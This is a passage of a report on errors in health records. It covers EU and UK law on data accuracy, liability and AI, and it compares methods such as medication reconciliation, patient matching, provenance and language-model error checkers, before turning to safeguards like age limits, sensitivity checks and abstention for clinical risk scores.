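This is probably because of how errors come to light and how hard they are to prove, rather than because the penalties are too small. A breach of the accuracy principle can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

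Controllers usually have to report a personal data breach to the regulator, but the GDPR defines such a breach as a breach of security that leads to outcomes such as the loss, alteration or disclosure of data. A hospital must normally notify the regulator if it emails a report to the wrong person, but not if a doctor picks the wrong diagnosis code, because that error doesn't breach security. Regulators therefore hear about leaks from the organisations themselves, but about false entries mostly from patients who notice them.

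Regulators often treat even a mix-up of patient records as a confidentiality case. In 2022 an Italian health authority put one patient's nursing notes in another patient's file and handed over the file. The misplaced notes made the file inaccurate, which could lead the next doctor to give the wrong treatment. The authority reported the error as a data breach, and the Italian regulator, the Garante Privacy, issued a reprimand. In a 2025 case, staff gave a woman's report to another patient with the same name after a computer fault at discharge. The Garante again issued a reprimand, citing confidentiality, security and the unlawful disclosure of health data.

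Disclosure is also easier to prove than a breach of accuracy, because the regulator only has to show that the wrong person received the document. For a breach of accuracy, it has to show that the entry was wrong for its purpose and that the controller failed to take a reasonable step. If the entry is a diagnosis, the regulator may lack the medical expertise to judge it, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission says of itself.

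A regulator that finds processing unlawful has little reason to also examine the data's quality. The Friuli authorities had to delete their profiles, accurate or not.

### Compensation under the GDPR

Fines go to the state, so a harmed patient has to claim compensation separately. Article 82 of the GDPR allows claims for material damage, such as lost earnings, and non-material damage, such as distress. The patient must prove an infringement, actual damage and a causal link between the two. A controller is not liable if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

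If a hospital and its supplier are both responsible for damage from the same processing, each is liable to the patient for the whole amount. The patient can claim everything from the hospital, which can then recover the supplier's share.

The CJEU clarified these conditions on 19 March 2026 in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (case C-526/24). An Austrian resident subscribed to a German optician's newsletter, soon afterwards asked for his data, and claimed compensation when the company refused. The company said he made such requests systematically to collect money.

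The CJEU held that even a first access request can be abusive, but only in exceptional cases, and the controller has to prove the abusive intention. It also held that people can claim compensation for a refusal of access without showing that anyone processed their data wrongly. The damage can be losing control over their data or not knowing whether an organisation has processed it. But they must have actually suffered that damage, and their own conduct must not be its main cause, so someone who hands over data only to create a claim gets no compensation.

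This helps patients who suspect an error. If a hospital refuses to show a woman the data behind her score, she may have a claim even if she cannot yet prove that the data are wrong. The last condition could matter when patients supply the information themselves. If a man wrongly tells a clerk that he has never smoked, the hospital could argue that his answer was the main cause of his low score, even though he did not intend to manufacture a claim.

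Distress is often easier to link to an error than physical harm is. The London man who received a false diabetes diagnosis could say what he had feared and why. A patient with a falsely low QRISK2 score who later had a heart attack would have to show that statins would probably have prevented the heart attack.

### Liability for defective software

Patients may also be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer of defective software. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Patients must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

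A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the case is so technically complex that proof is still excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court must then presume them. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. This could help a patient who has a wrong score but no access to the code that produced it.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not ordinary worry. It also excludes information itself, so a false diagnosis that a clerk types into a record is not a defective product. Software is probably defective, however, if it comes with a mapping table that turns a correct code into a wrong one. The 1985 directive still governs products already on the market, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software.

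### The AI Act's rules on data

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, adds duties for high-risk AI systems. These include systems used to triage emergency patients, decide who is eligible for public health care, or price health insurance, and AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval. A drug-interaction alert that only looks up pairs of drugs in a fixed table is probably not an AI system under the Act.

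Article 10 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system. The system's training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. The provider must also examine where the data came from, look for gaps, and check for biases that could affect people's health or rights. A provider that trained a model on backdated diagnoses without checking the dates would struggle to meet this standard.

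Article 26(4) of the EU AI Act requires the deployer, such as a hospital that uses the system, to ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It does not mention errors or outdated entries. "Representative" makes sense for data about a group of patients but hardly for one man's smoking status, so the GDPR's accuracy principle remains the main protection against a wrong entry about an individual.

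Neither duty applies yet. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 and the EU adopted in 2026 postponed both:

| High-risk system | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage and health insurance pricing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

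Until then, a hospital has to rely on the GDPR, the rules on medical devices and its contract with the supplier.

### AI scribes under UK device rules

The UK's MHRA has not classified AI scribes as medical devices, so suppliers can sell them without the safety and performance checks required for devices. The Next Web reports that 27 scribes are in use in England's health service, with no national oversight. In August 2026 guidance, the MHRA said that software that only transcribes speech is not a device, but software that suggests a diagnosis or treatment may be one.

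Suppliers therefore have an incentive to describe their products as simple transcription tools. Many scribes do more than transcribe, choosing what to include in a note and rephrasing it, but don't recommend treatment. A single missing word can still reverse the meaning of a test result, as in the "null demyelination" case. If the scribe is not a device, the practice that bought it and the clinician who signs the note have to catch such an error without assurance that a regulator has tested the product.

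## Which methods keep health data correct and current?

Hospitals and practices can use at least eight methods to find or prevent errors in health records. Several clearly reduce errors, but the evidence that they protect patients from harm is much weaker. The best evidence of protection comes from programmes in which staff corrected the medication list and also reviewed the treatment itself.

### Automated checks of entries

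Software can test each entry against rules as staff type it, or run the rules overnight on a whole database. The usual way of sorting such rules comes from the informatics researcher Michael Kahn and colleagues, who in 2016 merged the competing terms of earlier frameworks. According to *Improving a Secondary Use Health Data Warehouse*, they reviewed frameworks from 1996 to 2013 and added workshops and interviews with people in the health industry. Their categories are conformance (the entry has the right format), completeness (the entry exists) and plausibility (the entry could be true). Here is one sample rule for each:

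1. Conformance: reject a birth date unless it is a real calendar date with a four-digit year.
2. Completeness: warn the practice if more than 10% of its adult patients have no coded smoking status.
3. Plausibility: reject an adult height below 50 cm or above 280 cm.

The height rule rejects an entry of 6 cm, which a clerk might type for a man who is six feet tall. If he weighs 80 kg, that height would give him a body mass index above 22,000. But the rule accepts 106 cm for a woman who is 160 cm tall. If she weighs 80 kg, her body mass index comes out at 71 instead of 31. Tighter limits would catch this error but also reject correct entries for people who are that short, so it is better to refuse only impossible values and ask for confirmation of unlikely ones.

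Rules can also compare entries with each other. *Improving the Quality and Utility of Electronic Health Record Data through Ontologies* (Lin, Arabandi and colleagues, 2023) describes pre-surgery questionnaires that ask all patients the same sex-specific questions. A teenage boy might answer, as a joke, that his teeth hurt more during his period. A nurse would discount this, but software will store it unless a rule links the question to the patient's sex. Lin and colleagues also complain that record systems, unlike mobile phones, don't suggest corrections for misspelt words. That feature alone could have prevented many of the misspelt allergy entries that alerts fail to recognise.

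The research network Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI) offers a free tool, the Data Quality Dashboard, for checking whole databases. It runs more than 3,000 checks, based on Kahn's categories, on data in the network's common format. Each check calculates the percentage of entries that fail and compares it with a limit. The dashboard usually runs on a research copy of the data, so somebody still has to correct the original record.

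These checks miss any error that looks normal, such as type 1 diabetes recorded instead of type 2, a potassium result from another patient with the same name, or an outdated smoking entry. Published work on the checks mostly describes how to build and run them. *Clinical Research Informatics*, a review of a decade of research, reports that medical centres and research platforms are setting up programmes to run such checks continuously. However, a hospital cannot tell from a drop in failed checks whether fewer patients come to harm.

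### Medication reconciliation

Medication reconciliation means checking a recorded list of medicines against other sources and the patient's own account, and resolving the differences. A pharmacist or trained assistant asks the patient what he takes, checks the answer against another source, such as the pharmacy's records, and compares the result with the hospital's orders. The prescriber decides which differences are mistakes. At discharge, staff compare the lists again and send the updated list to the patient and the GP. This catches missing, outdated and duplicate medicines and wrong doses.

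The two MARQUIS studies tested medication reconciliation in ordinary hospitals. In the first, five American hospitals could choose from a set of recommended measures, with an experienced physician as mentor. Discrepancies, meaning unintended differences between the medicines a patient was actually taking and the hospital's orders, fell by 8% a month relative to the earlier trend. But Schnipper's *Effects of a multifaceted medication reconciliation quality improvement intervention on patient safety* reports no reduction in potentially harmful discrepancies. Discrepancies increased at two hospitals that installed a new record system during the study.

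*An On-Treatment Analysis of the MARQUIS Study* examined which hospital measures were associated with fewer potentially harmful medication discrepancies among 791 patients. Discrepancies fell where hospitals defined responsibilities, trained staff, or hired people to reconcile medicines at discharge, but rose with two other measures. The hospitals had chosen their own measures, so other differences between them may explain part of these results.

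MARQUIS2 covered 18 hospitals in the United States and Canada, 17 of which supplied enough data. On about one randomly chosen patient each weekday, study pharmacists took a thorough medication history and compared it with the medication orders. Schnipper, Reyes Nieva and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of a Medication Reconciliation Toolkit to Improve Patient Safety (MARQUIS2)*, found that discrepancies fell from 2.85 to 0.98 per patient. However, the study had no control hospitals, and all the participating hospitals had applied to take part. This time the researchers did not assess which discrepancies could have caused harm. They also mention reports of hospitals where staff tick a box to say they have reconciled the medicines, with no gain in safety.

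Controlled studies confirm that reconciliation reduces discrepancies. In a randomised trial in Colombian emergency departments, included in the review *What is the evidence that a pharmacy team working in an acute*, 93.6% of patients had at least one discrepancy when a doctor took their history, compared with 60.7% when a pharmacist did. *Evaluation of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation at county hospitals in China*, which did not assign patients at random, reports discrepancies at discharge for 79.8% of patients without pharmacist-led reconciliation and 65.7% of those with it. The share of patients who returned to hospital hardly differed (10.4% and 9.6%).

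Two larger trials looked mainly for benefits to patients and did not find them. *Effect of an Electronic Medication Reconciliation Intervention on Adverse Drug Events* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2019) studied 3,491 patients on four hospital units in Montreal. On two of the units, software retrieved every drug that pharmacies had dispensed to the patient in the past three months and showed them alongside the drugs prescribed in hospital. Doctors had to stop, change or continue each drug before they could complete a discharge prescription. The software then faxed the changes, with reasons, to the patient's usual doctors and pharmacies. Discrepancies fell, but adverse drug events, emergency visits and readmissions over the next 30 days did not. The trial was designed to detect a fall in adverse drug events from 15% to 10% of patients, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

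*Effect of Medication Reconciliation at Hospital Admission on 30-Day Returns to Hospital* (Ceschi, Noseda and colleagues, 2021) studied patients in southern Switzerland who were at high risk because they were aged 85 or over, took more than ten medicines, or both. Of the 866 who received reconciliation, 830 had at least one discrepancy, typically six. Yet 39.3% of the 866 made an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days, against 39.5% of the 836 others. The comparison is slightly unfair to reconciliation because another 496 patients assigned to it never received it and were left out of the analysis, so the reconciled group had more people who met both risk criteria.

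Several things could explain why better lists did not lead to fewer returns to hospital. Many discrepancies are minor; in the Colombian trial, a third were unlikely to cause harm. People also return to hospital for reasons unrelated to their medicines. An accurate list can still include a drug that is bad for the patient. Some patients also don't follow the new list at home. *Failure to follow medication changes made at hospital discharge*, a later analysis of the Montreal patients, links this to adverse events.

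More extensive programmes have had better results. Tamblyn and colleagues note that only programmes combining a medication review with a pharmacist's follow-up after discharge had reduced adverse events. Ceschi and colleagues cite a Danish trial in which a review at admission and reconciliation at discharge reduced emergency visits and readmissions over six months. But the programme did not significantly reduce readmissions caused by medicines, so better medication may not fully explain the results.

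### Patient matching

Patient matching software checks whether two records belong to the same person. It can find duplicate records and prevent staff from creating more, but it can also merge two people's records by mistake.

A common method of matching records, which the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out in 1969, adds points for each field that agrees and subtracts points for each that does not. For each field, it requires the probability *m* that the field agrees if the records belong to the same person, and the probability *u* that it agrees if they belong to different people.

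points for agreement = log₂(m ÷ u)

points for disagreement = log₂((1 − m) ÷ (1 − u))

Each point doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person. The probabilities in this example are invented, and the points rounded.

| Field | m | u | If it agrees | If it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | 90% | 0.1% | +10 | −3 |
| Birth date | 97% | 0.005% | +14 | −5 |
| Address | 80% | 0.05% | +11 | −2 |

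A matching birth date adds the most points because two strangers rarely share one. A different address subtracts few points because people move. The match score is the sum of the points, and the software merges any pair of records whose score reaches the threshold.

| Pair of records | Score | Threshold 8 | Threshold 20 | Threshold 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One woman, nothing changed | 35 | Correct merge | Correct merge | Correct merge |
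| One woman who has moved | 22 | Correct merge | Correct merge | Missed match |
| Twin sisters living together | 22 | False merge | False merge | Correctly separate |
| Father and son, same name and address | 16 | False merge | Correctly separate | Correctly separate |
| One woman who has married, changed her name and moved | 9 | Correct merge | Missed match | Missed match |

Raising the threshold prevents false merges but causes more missed matches. No threshold separates the twins from the woman who moved, because both pairs score 22. The method treats the fields as independent, but twins share a birth date and often an address because they are twins. Adding another field, such as a national patient number, would help more than changing the threshold.

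A large database also needs a higher threshold. If a hospital has a million patients and one of them has just registered again, the odds that a randomly chosen old record is the right one are about one in a million. That is equivalent to starting at −20 points, so a score of 20 means only an even chance that the records match.

False merges are usually worse than missed matches. A merged file can show one twin's allergy as the other's, and staff then have to work out which entries belong to whom. A duplicate can hide an allergy too, but joining two files is easier than separating one. Hospitals can therefore use two thresholds. For example, they might merge records automatically above a score of 30, keep them apart below 8, and let a clerk decide in between. With these thresholds, a clerk would have to review four of the five pairs.

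Matching can't detect an entry that a doctor makes in the wrong patient's file, because the file's name and birth date are correct. Asking clinicians to confirm the patient's identity can prevent some of these errors. In a randomised trial with about 4,000 clinicians in New York, Adelman and colleagues (2013) had some of them retype the patient's initials, sex and age before placing an order. This reduced probable wrong-patient orders by about 40%. The researchers counted orders that a clinician cancelled within minutes and then placed for another patient, so the result mostly covers mistakes that clinicians noticed themselves.

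### Patients who check their own records

Patients can catch plausible errors that software and staff may miss, such as an operation they never had or a medicine they stopped taking last year. They need access to their records to do this, and somebody has to invite their corrections, check them and change the record.

A medication module in an American patient portal asked patients to review their recorded medicines before appointments and passed their corrections to the doctor. Schnipper and colleagues (2012) compared 267 patients who used it with 274 at practices without it. On average, 42% of each patient's medicines in the first group had an unexplained discrepancy between the record and what the patient took, against 51% in the second. Discrepancies that could have caused severe harm were also less common (0.03 per patient against 0.08). Because the first group included only patients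 who actually used the module, they may have been more careful with their medicines to begin with.

Staff can also ask patients directly, which reaches those who never log in. Digital Health and Care Wales' *Meeting the Requirements Data Accuracy*, guidance on Article 5(1)(d) of the UK GDPR, says organisations should check accuracy at every patient contact, but it doesn't specify which facts to check. If one question takes 30 seconds, a practice with 100 contacts a day would need 50 minutes a day to ask it.

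This method misses errors that the patient also believes or cannot recognise. For example, few people can tell whether a code for kidney disease gives the right stage.

### Testing old labels again

Some wrong entries stay in the record because both doctor and patient believe them. The best-studied example is a recorded penicillin allergy, which a clinician can check in three steps.

The clinician first asks about the original reaction to penicillin. A score called PEN-FAST gives two points if the reaction was in the past five years, two if it was anaphylaxis, severe swelling or a severe skin reaction, and one if it needed treatment. A total below three means low risk. A low-risk patient then swallows a dose of penicillin under observation. If the patient has no reaction, staff remove the allergy from the active list, record the test, and tell the patient, the GP and the pharmacy.

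The PALACE trial (2023) compared this direct test with the older practice of doing skin tests first, in about 380 low-risk adults. One patient in each group had an allergic reaction within an hour of the dose. The trial therefore supports using the quicker direct test to remove most low-risk labels, but people with a history of severe reactions need a specialist.

A false penicillin allergy label can do harm because doctors choose other antibiotics, which may work less well or encourage resistant bacteria. In British general practice records, Blumenthal and colleagues (2018) found that patients with a penicillin allergy label had a 69% higher risk of MRSA, a resistant infection, and a 26% higher risk of *C. difficile*, a bowel infection. These patients may have differed in other ways, so the figures do not prove that removing the label prevents infections, but the choice of antibiotics is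 a plausible explanation.

Other diagnoses deserve retesting too. Aaron and colleagues (2017) retested 613 Canadian adults whose doctors had diagnosed asthma in the previous five years, and ruled out current asthma in 203 (33%). Some had probably recovered, and others may never have had asthma.

Like any correction, the result of a penicillin allergy test has to reach every copy of the record. Some patients also keep avoiding penicillin because they don't trust the result.

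### Provenance and time stamps

FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data, has a record type called Provenance that shows where an entry came from. Suppose summarising software reads "possible heart failure" in an old letter and adds heart failure to a patient's problem list. The Provenance record could look like this:

| FHIR field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| target | The entry described | Heart failure on the problem list |
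| occurred | When the activity took place | 3 March 2026 |
| recorded | When the system stored this information | 3 March 2026, 14:02 |
| agent | Who or what took part, and in what role | The software, as assembler; a named doctor, as verifier |
| entity | What the entry came from | Cardiology letter of 10 January 2026 |

A doctor who doubts the diagnosis can use the last row to find the letter and see the word "possible" in it. A program can use the same fields to ignore diagnoses that no clinician has verified, or to count ten copies of one letter as a single piece of evidence.

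One time stamp is rarely enough for a piece of health data. A patient may develop diabetes in January, have a blood test in March and get the diagnosis code in May. A risk score must account for how old the information is, and its developers need to know when it became available. Recording a separate time for each diagnosis would also mean developers don't have to backdate diagnoses to admission.

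Provenance doesn't correct errors by itself. A false diagnosis can have a complete and accurate provenance record, and that record is useless if the next program drops it on import. Lin and colleagues recommend that every data element include its context and provenance, but they base this on a position paper, not a trial. The main work is building the software, since the system can fill in most fields without asking the clinician.

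### End-to-end tests of mappings and interfaces

An end-to-end test enters a made-up patient in one system and checks the result in the last system that uses the data. For the invented heart-risk formula, the test patient might be a non-smoker with a diabetes code and a blood pressure of 130 mmHg. The formula should give a risk of 11.9%. If the screen shows 5.7%, the diabetes code was lost on the way.

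The tester needs a patient for every code that the formula should recognise, because a mapping table can be right for one diabetes code and wrong for another. Once staff have recorded the correct results, software can repeat the tests after each change to a program, vocabulary or mapping. Tests like these could have exposed the QRISK2 mapping errors in England and the wrong drug numbers of US veterans.

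Staff should repeat the tests even when another hospital has already run them on the same product. Lin and colleagues report that physicians who move between hospitals using the same vendor's system find the two versions as different as Spanish and Italian. The same term can also need a different code depending on where in the system a clinician uses it.

In a voluntary test, staff at American hospitals enter simulated patients and dangerous prescriptions into their software and note whether it warns them. Classen and colleagues (2020) found that the average hospital's system caught 54% of the problems in 2009 and 66% in 2018. The test measures how well the software works, not how many patients are injured, because a pharmacist may stop a real order that the software lets through.

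A test covers only the cases that somebody thought of, so hospitals can also count important codes every day. If the number of patients with a diabetes code drops by a third overnight, a transfer has probably failed. Neither method shows whether a patient's code was right in the first place.

### Language models that look for contradictions

A language model can compare entries that no rule connects, such as a letter about insulin and a problem list without diabetes. Researchers often measure related skills with *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 3,848 clinical texts, each of which is correct or contains one error. Most are exam questions rewritten as notes, some with a wrong answer inserted. The other 488 are real notes from hospitals in Seattle. Medical students altered half of these, and each alteration had to contradict at least two other parts of the note,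 so the Seattle notes are the better test of finding contradictions.

In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026) tested models from 2025. They also had a model study its mistakes on practice notes and rewrite its instructions. The table shows how often each checker was right about whether a note contained an error.

| Checker | All test notes | Exam-based notes | Seattle notes |
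|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | 81.3% | 76.0% |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5, rewritten instructions | 78.5% | 81.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5, standard instructions | 66.9% | 72.0% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard instructions | 65.8% | 62.5% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, rewritten instructions | 69.0% | 70.0% | 67.1% |

Answering "error" every time would score 51%. Better instructions brought GPT-5 close to the doctors overall, though it still scored below both on the Seattle notes. The doctors checked only 569 of the 925 test notes, so small differences mean little. Newer models probably score higher. Qwen3-32B is weaker, but a hospital can run it on its own computers without sending patient data to a company.

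#### False alarms

An accuracy figure can hide many false alarms. OpenAI's o1-preview, an older model, scored 67.5% on MEDEC. The detailed results imply that it caught about 452 of the 475 errors but also flagged about 278 of the 450 correct notes. At that rate, a hospital using it would get warnings about most of its correct records.

Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested for this weakness with pairs of notes that differ in one sentence. A model passes only if it flags the note with the error and clears the correct one, and random guessing passes 25% of pairs. Of 15 models, 13 scored below 25%. They often pointed to the right sentence but gave both versions the same verdict. The models were open, small to medium in size, and tested without special instructions or examples, and the leading commercial models may do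 better.

Errors in real records may be much rarer than in these tests, so false alarms would matter even more, as they do with codes for rare diseases. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 entries are wrong. A checker that finds all 100 but also flags 10% of the correct entries produces 1,090 alarms, of which 9% are real. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a similar false-alarm rate in *MedPhysBench* (2026), where it wrongly rejected 10.7% of correct results, although that test covered medical physics calculations and not patient records. In 11 of the 16 wrong rejections, it proposed a value that it had calculated itself in a matched exercise, so its own calculation errors apparently caused those rejections.

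Extra checks can reduce false alarms when looking for errors in radiology reports. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025) compared three ways of finding such errors. The share of alarms that pointed to real errors rose from 6.3% with the simplest method to 15.9% with the most thorough. Per 1,000 reports, that is roughly 190 alarms with 12 real errors, compared with about 90 alarms with 14. If a radiologist needs two minutes to check each alarm, finding one real error takes about 32 minutes with the simplest method and 13 with the most thorough.

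A narrower task can give much better results. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes a model trained to compare reports with evidence from the image. The model flagged 97.7% of the inconsistent items and only 0.6% of the consistent ones. If one item in 100 were inconsistent, about 62% of its flags would be correct. However, the researchers built the test for this purpose, and half its items were inconsistent, so real reports may be harder.

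#### Tests on real records

Checkers are difficult to test on real records because nobody has a list of the errors. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) first considered using codes from earlier medication reviews as the correct answers. But doctors changed the medicines within three months of 30.8% of the reviews coded as finding a problem and 30.2% of those coded as finding none. The codes evidently gave little information about which patients had problems, so an experienced clinician judged each case instead.

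*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest live test here, covering 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. For about half the clinicians, a language model read the notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to open a red signal, for example one for missing vital signs, before they could continue. Physicians who later rated the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Because the physicians judged care from the notes, some of the gain may reflect better documentation.

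The benefit to patients is less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which made the model. Penda had to relax its criteria during testing because the tool raised too many red alerts about gaps in patients' histories.

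If every note repeats the same false diagnosis, there is no contradiction for a language model to find, so even a more accurate model would miss the error. MEDEC does not measure whether a model can recognise outdated data across years of records, and *MedErrBench* (2026) reports that MEDEC covers only one language and a limited range of errors.

### Cost, staff time and effect on patients

The methods that leave the least for staff to decide are usually the cheapest to run. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran dozens of open models on medical tests for less than one US cent per question. A full patient record would cost more to process because it is much longer than a test question, but the staff time spent on alarms will usually still cost more than the computing.

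| Method | Main burden | Effect on errors | Effect on patient harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | Writing rules, answering warnings | Stop impossible entries | Not shown |
| Medication reconciliation | About an hour per patient | Fewer discrepancies in controlled studies | None found for reconciliation alone; some benefit with a medication review |
| Patient matching | Clerks check doubtful pairs | Fewer duplicates, some false merges | Not shown |
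| Patients' own checks | Staff verify the corrections | Fewer medication discrepancies | Fewer potentially severe discrepancies; injuries not measured |
| Retesting old labels | A supervised test | Removes many false labels | Plausible, but not proved |
| Provenance | Building the software | Helps staff trace errors | Not shown |
| End-to-end tests | Writing test cases | Reveal lost codes and missing warnings | Not shown |
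| Language models | Minutes per alarm | Fewer clinical errors in Nairobi | No significant change |

Reconciliation takes by far the most staff time. In the Swiss trial, it took a median of 55 minutes per patient, of which 40 were spent searching and comparing sources and reporting the differences. A hospital that admits 20 such patients a day would need more than 18 hours of staff time, or at least two full-time staff. Electronic dispensing records can shorten the search. In Quebec, they contained over 40% more medicines than the emergency department's notes.

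Tamblyn and colleagues want hospital accreditation rules to focus on whatever reduces adverse events among patients whose medicines change a lot, instead of requiring reconciliation. That seems sensible, although the Swiss trial also selected patients at high risk and found no benefit. A hospital with one spare pharmacist would probably do more good if she reviewed the treatment of a few high-risk patients and phoned them after discharge than if she corrected every patient's medication list.

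## What can clinical AI do when the record may be wrong?

Even carefully checked hospital records will contain some errors, so clinical AI needs safeguards when decisions are made. It can reject entries that are too old, show which data a score is based on, test whether a doubtful entry meaningfully changes the score, and withhold the score if it does.

### How old may an input be?

An age limit is the point after which software treats an entry as unknown instead of current. A sensible limit depends on how fast the true value changes, how much measurements vary by chance, and how close the patient is to a treatment threshold.

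Rose, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *How often should self-monitoring of blood pressure be repeated?*, analysed home blood pressure readings from 814 people in two British trials whose medicines stayed the same. The average pressure hardly changed in a year, but individuals drifted up or down. In the larger trial, this drift had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.7 mmHg per month, while one person's readings within a month had a standard deviation of 5.1 mmHg. Only the drift adds up over time, so it exceeds this chance variation after roughly seven months.

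The table shows their estimates for someone whose true systolic pressure starts at 130 mmHg, where doctors consider more treatment from 135.

| Time since the start | New reading is 135 or more | True rise | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15.2% | 0.1% | 15.0% |
| 6 months | 18.4% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| 12 months | 25.6% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

A raised blood pressure reading within a year of the last one is more likely to be chance than a real change. Rose and colleagues conclude that people with controlled blood pressure can repeat the measurements after 12 months, but advise more care when a reading is within about 5 mmHg of the threshold. Twelve months is therefore a reasonable age limit for a heart-risk score. If a patient starts a new blood pressure medicine, clinical AI should treat the earlier reading as no longer valid, however recent it is.

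How recent a blood test of kidney function needs to be depends on its use. A year-old result may be good enough for a long-term forecast in a healthy adult. But severe illness can damage the kidneys within days, so software that suggests drug doses in hospital needs a result from the current illness. *Dashboards to Improve Extractability of Cardiovascular Indicators*, a study from Utrecht, used laboratory values only from within 21 days of an appointment and blood pressures only from within seven. A related Utrecht study, *Asking informed consent may lead to significant participation bias*, used the same windows and recorded anything outside them as missing. *Performance of the Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events Calculator*, a study of American veterans, looked back 12 months. The Utrecht limits were stricter because the researchers wanted to describe patients at one hospital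 visit.

Smoking status can change overnight, so the age limit for a recorded status should depend on the answer. "Never smoked" is unlikely to become outdated in a 60-year-old, but a current smoker should be asked again every year, and someone who "stopped last month" should be asked sooner. The software also needs the date of quitting. GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, lists people who recently stopped smoking among those whose heart risk the usual tools may underestimate.

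Risk scores also need a limit on how old they can be. An English quality indicator, NICE's *Cardiovascular disease prevention*, counts patients who have had a heart-risk score in the past three years. If the blood pressure reading was already a year old when the practice calculated the score, a doctor who relies on that score three years later is using a four-year-old reading.

### Showing the inputs

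A clinician can question an old entry only if its age is visible. New Zealand's PREDICT tool, which *The impact of a point-of-care testing device on CVD risk assessment completion* describes, fills in a form from the patient's record and lets the doctor or nurse correct it. The provenance standards for health data can supply the date and source of each entry. A practice might then see this beside a woman's score:

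- Risk 13.0%, treatment offered from 10%
- Current smoker (GP, 2019)
- Blood pressure 140 mmHg (nurse, 12 months ago)
- Diabetes: no entry, and no blood sugar test since 2021

A ten-minute appointment may not leave time to resolve all three doubtful inputs, so the software can work out which one to ask about first.

### The sensitivity check

A sensitivity check recalculates the score with each doubtful input changed, to see whether the decision would change too. It has four steps:

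1. List the inputs that are missing, past their age limit or in conflict with another entry.
2. Choose a plausible alternative for each.
3. Recalculate the score with each alternative, and then with combinations of them.
4. Use the score if every result leads to the same decision. Otherwise, send the case to a person, together with the input that changed the result.

For the blood pressure, the figures from Rose and colleagues suggest an alternative. A year of drift and the chance variation together have a standard deviation of about 10 mmHg. With the invented risk score used earlier, the woman's results are:

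| Version of her record | Log-odds | Risk | Treatment offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | −1.9 | 13.0% | Yes |
| Blood pressure 10 mmHg lower | −2.1 | 10.9% | Yes |
| Blood pressure 10 mmHg higher | −1.7 | 15.4% | Yes |
| Has diabetes | −1.1 | 25.0% | Yes |
| No longer smokes | −2.6 | 6.9% | No |

Only the smoking entry changes the decision, so the practice should ask her whether she still smokes. If she does, it can offer treatment without waiting for a diabetes test. If she quit years ago, the software has to run the check again from a risk of 6.9%. The missing diabetes entry then matters, because diabetes would raise her risk to 14.2%, so she needs a blood test before anyone decides on treatment.

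Changing one doubtful input at a time can miss the combined effect of several errors. A man whose record lists him as a smoker with diabetes and a blood pressure of 140 mmHg has a calculated risk of 25.0%. If only the smoking entry or only the diabetes entry is wrong, his risk stays above 10%, but if both are wrong, it drops to 6.9%. With a simple formula, a computer can calculate the risk for all 1,024 combinations of ten doubtful yes-or-no inputs almost instantly.

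The result also depends on how large a change the designers test. A blood pressure 20 mmHg lower would bring the woman's risk down to 9.1% and reverse the decision. A practice should therefore set the test ranges in advance, or staff may widen or narrow them to get the answer they expect. A more serious gap is that the check tests only entries the software flags as doubtful. A false diabetes code from last week is recent and has the right format, so the software would not flag it.

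### Declining to answer

Many tools give a score even when facts are missing. The online demonstrator for QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2, tells users to leave cholesterol, blood pressure and weight blank if they don't know them. *Identification of patients for clinical risk assessment by prediction of cardiovascular risk* describes one way of filling such gaps. The method assumes that a patient with no smoking entry doesn't smoke, and replaces missing blood pressure and cholesterol values with survey averages for similar people, grouped into 256 categories.

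Such assumptions are useful for deciding whom to call in, but they are a poor guide to the particular patient. The e-Nudge trial in English general practices separated these two uses. *Protocol for the 'e-Nudge trial'* (Holt, Thorogood and colleagues, 2006) describes software that looked for patients under 75 with incomplete data whose risk would exceed 20% if it assumed values for the gaps. The software then alerted the doctor that the patient "may be at high cardiovascular risk" and listed the values that were missing or out of date.

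Software should withhold a score when an essential input is missing or impossible, which researchers call abstention. PREDICT, for example, requires a smoking status and a cholesterol result before it calculates anything. Software should also abstain when a sensitivity check shows that doubtful data could change the decision and nobody can resolve the doubt that day.

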